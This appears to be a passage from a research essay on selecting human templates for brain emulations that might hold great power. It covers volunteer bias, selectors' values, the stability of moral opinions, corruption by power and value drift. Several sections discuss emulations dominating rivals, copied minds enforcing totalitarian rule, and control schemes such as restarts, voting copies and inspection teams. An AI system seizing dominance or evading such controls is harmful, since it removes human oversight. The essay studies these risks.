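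People willing to undergo a scan may be less cautious than average about their values changing. There are no data behind this argument, but even a weak link would matter. If willingness correlated at −.2 with caution and only the most willing 1 in 1,000 people came forward, they would be about 0.7 SDs less cautious than average before the committee had tested anyone. A destructive scan would also put off parents of young children, so the pool might lack people with strong attachments, whom the committee has good reason to want.

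Volunteers may also have unusual opinions about death. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed her body and built an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. Volunteering would be an enormous sacrifice for someone who thinks that scanning kills her, but someone who expects to wake up in the computer may simply want to live longer.

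Researchers could avoid relying on reckless volunteers by scanning brains that people had arranged to have preserved after a natural death. A dying person risks little by agreeing, although people who pay for preservation are still unusually keen to go on living. Early volunteers might also care a good deal about keeping their goals stable, because enthusiasm for uploading seems to go with concern about AI safety. That link may be weaker than it looks, because the average enthusiast may never have thought about AI risk, even though people who worry about AI often like the idea of uploading.

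A regulator or a single authorised project could turn away careless volunteers and forbid random self-modification. This works only while no rival accepts the people it rejects. Oesterheld describes an ugly form of this competition, in which scanned children adapt more easily to life as emulations, and countries ruthless enough to scan them gain an advantage.

### The choosers' own values

Whoever sets the test also decides what counts as a good person, and different selectors could sincerely call very different candidates impartial. An effective altruist organisation might use the expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus scales, which favour people who care about the distant future and about helping larger groups. A religious charity might prefer somebody who had nursed the sick for 20 years, and reject anyone who would harm one person to save several. A panel that tested for skill in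 philosophy would probably shortlist atheists.

A government would have a strong reason not to want an impartial template. In the earlier example, a parochial mind gave its one billion compatriots 59% of the world's resources, while an impartial one would give them 12.5%, nearly four fifths less. Voters might not forgive a government that chose the impartial mind. To avoid that, the government could easily drop the questions about foreigners and keep the ones about fairness between neighbours. A company would be similarly tempted to favour its shareholders.

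Shulman argues that states might want emulations because they could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force that all share its outlook. They could replace each copy with a fresh one before its views changed. He adds that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He is reasoning from incentives, since nobody has yet had the chance to make such a choice.

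### One template or several

Choosing several people who differ would weaken the influence of any one chooser, and it might do more for fairness than the test. Suppose the world consists of eight nations of a billion people each, and each nation supplies one template. Each template gives a compatriot ten times as much weight as an outsider. If each copy controls an eighth of the world's resources, it gives 59% of its share to its own nation and about 6% to each of the others. Every nation then receives exactly 12.5%, as it would from a single impartial ruler.

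This is a serious challenge to the case for selecting by impartiality, because eight ordinary patriots achieve the same result without any questionnaire. But having eight patriots protects only groups that have a template of their own. Animals, future generations and minorities whose own government dislikes them could not send one, so impartial concern in each of the eight would still matter for them.

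The templates would also have to differ in more than nationality. If one committee picked all eight with the same test, the eight might share the same mistaken theory of welfare, and a vote among them would not correct it.

More templates also mean more chances of copying somebody dangerous. Suppose 1% of the people who pass the screening are malevolent. With one template, the risk of a malevolent ruler is 1%. With ten, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is malevolent. If decisions require six votes out of ten, this hardly matters, because the chance that six or more are malevolent is about one in five billion, assuming the committee's errors are independent. If any one of the ten can overpower the rest, the danger is about ten times as great as with a single template.

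*3. Uploading* predicts the second situation. It argues that uploads would compete, and that whoever improved their own intelligence fastest could dominate the others. One of its proposals, that all copies of a person share the original's single vote, would help a little, because nobody could win an election by copying herself. Shulman suggests that rival groups of copies could form joint inspection teams, in which any member could raise the alarm if another broke the rules. Somebody would have to enforce both schemes before one of the copies pulled ahead.

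### How stable moral opinions are

Ordinary people's moral opinions are less stable over short periods than one might expect. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial stories, including the footbridge dilemma, and asked them again about a week later with the characters' names changed. The two sets of answers correlated at .66 on average. About 14% of the judgments switched between "should do it" and "should not", and over half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one story.

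Few of the people who changed an answer seemed to have found a reason to. People who said that thinking or discussion had altered their view made less than a fifth of the changes. In a third round, people who had changed an answer before were more likely to change it again. Some of the instability may come from careless answering, and the stories test attitudes to instrumental harm more than impartial concern. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found mostly similar retest correlations for other moral questionnaires, so a committee should test its candidates several times and average the results.

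The long-term evidence mainly concerns broad values. The closest of these to impartial concern is universalism, which in this research means understanding, tolerating and protecting all people and nature. Economists use the same word for a different trait, which they measure by having people divide money. Nezlek reports in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* that Europeans who endorse universalism more strongly are also more favourable towards immigrants and refugees. Benevolence, which emphasises caring and trust, was either unrelated to these attitudes or linked to less favourable ones. Universalism is an imperfect stand-in for impartial beneficence, since kidney donors did not score higher on it than other people.

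Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. Universalism scores from the first and last surveys correlated at .47, not far below the .56 correlation between the first two surveys, which were only a year apart. If people's values hardly change in a year, most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is measurement error, and the values themselves would correlate at about .47/.56, or .84, over the following 11 years. The top 1% of scorers in the first survey would be about 1.5 SDs above average a year later and about 1.25 SDs above it after 12 years. Most of their apparent decline is therefore the regression to the mean that happens whenever people are selected for high scores on an imperfect measure.

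The youngest generation changed the most. Leijen and colleagues compared each participant's order of importance for nine values in 2008 and 2020. The two orders correlated at .48 on average among Millennials and .64 among Baby Boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, similarly found, among German peace activists and in a representative German sample, that values keep developing in adulthood but more slowly than before. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier studies that cover the whole of adult life, but the evidence favours a template aged 50 over one aged 22.

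It is unclear whether joining a movement raises impartiality scores. Students who become effective altruists do so while their values are still changing, and among friends who admire high scorers. To find out, researchers would have to test people before they joined, some years later, and again after some of them had left. Those who left would interest a committee most, because a copy might lose touch with the whole movement.

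### What power does to people

None of the Dutch or German participants gained great power during the study, so it doesn't show whether their impartial beneficence would survive it. *3. Uploading* argues from history that power would corrupt an emulation, since hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well. It concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. This matters because most of them fought for power and may have been ruthless before they got it. If so, choosing a ruler who never sought power would avoid much of the problem.

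Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving power to people who didn't compete for it. In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, participants led groups and decided how much money they and their followers received. They could pay themselves more by making the group as a whole poorer, and leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice did this more. Those who had tested as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This result is discouraging for a plan that relies on a personality score.

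Other findings in this field have not replicated. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at taking another person's perspective. A later project, Many Labs 3, repeated one of their experiments with students at about 20 universities and found practically no effect. Even a solid result from an hour in a laboratory would be weak evidence of how power affects someone over a century without rivals.

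*3. Uploading* gives two further arguments for pessimism. The first is that dictators almost never retire, because by the time they might want to, they have made so many enemies that giving up power is no longer safe. A copied ruler who had agreed to a ten-year term could reach the same conclusion in her ninth year. The second is that even a very moral person might become a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat". As a remedy, the paper proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. But anyone who could build such an AI would no longer need to copy a person to get a safe one.

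### Change in a copied mind

People's values may stay fairly stable over a decade, but an emulation could live through a decade very quickly. If universalism kept drifting at the rate estimated from the Dutch data, only about a fifth of a template's original lead would remain after a century. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience that century in about five weeks. This calculation is crude, because drift seems to slow after youth and there are no data on minds that are 150 years old.

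Such an emulation would also be lonely. If a living friend took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours to the emulation. It could slow down for conversation, but then it would lose its speed advantage. A project with enough hardware could run a small group of emulations together, and since humans lived in small bands for most of their history, that might be enough company. Nobody knows whether concern for eight billion people would last if they all seemed almost motionless.

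Life as an emulation could change values in different directions. Oesterheld suggests that emulations might care more about animals, because they would not need to eat them or test drugs on them. Drawing on Hanson's forecast, he also suggests they might care less about suffering if they rarely suffered themselves.

An emulation might also change itself deliberately. Salamon warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". Nezlek found that Europeans who endorsed universalism more strongly reported lower well-being. A copy who found it painful to care about everyone might start with an edit that looks harmless, turning the feeling down a little, and would then be less reluctant to turn it down further. Competition could also weaken this concern, even in copies that didn't want to weaken it. Shulman argues that if an edit made emulations more productive but sometimes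 changed their values, those who refused it might be unable to pay for the hardware they ran on.

Forethought suggests restarting a copy in its original state for each important decision, so that it has had no time to drift. Several copies could also vote. If each departs from its settled view in 10% of cases, independently of the others, a majority of three copies will do so in about 3% of cases and a majority of nine in fewer than 0.1%. Voting can't correct a change that affects all the copies in the same way, such as growing used to obedience.

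A freshly restarted ruler would know nothing of what had happened since her scan, so somebody would have to brief her and could steer her decisions by leaving things out. Forethought proposes briefing several copies differently and letting them argue. That should catch a careless omission, but not one that every briefing shared.

Constant restarts would also preserve whatever the template was wrong about on the day of the scan. Godwin needed several years, and a reading of Hume, to see that he had been unfair to family affection. A copy of the younger Godwin that was reset to its saved state every month would never have recognized that mistake.
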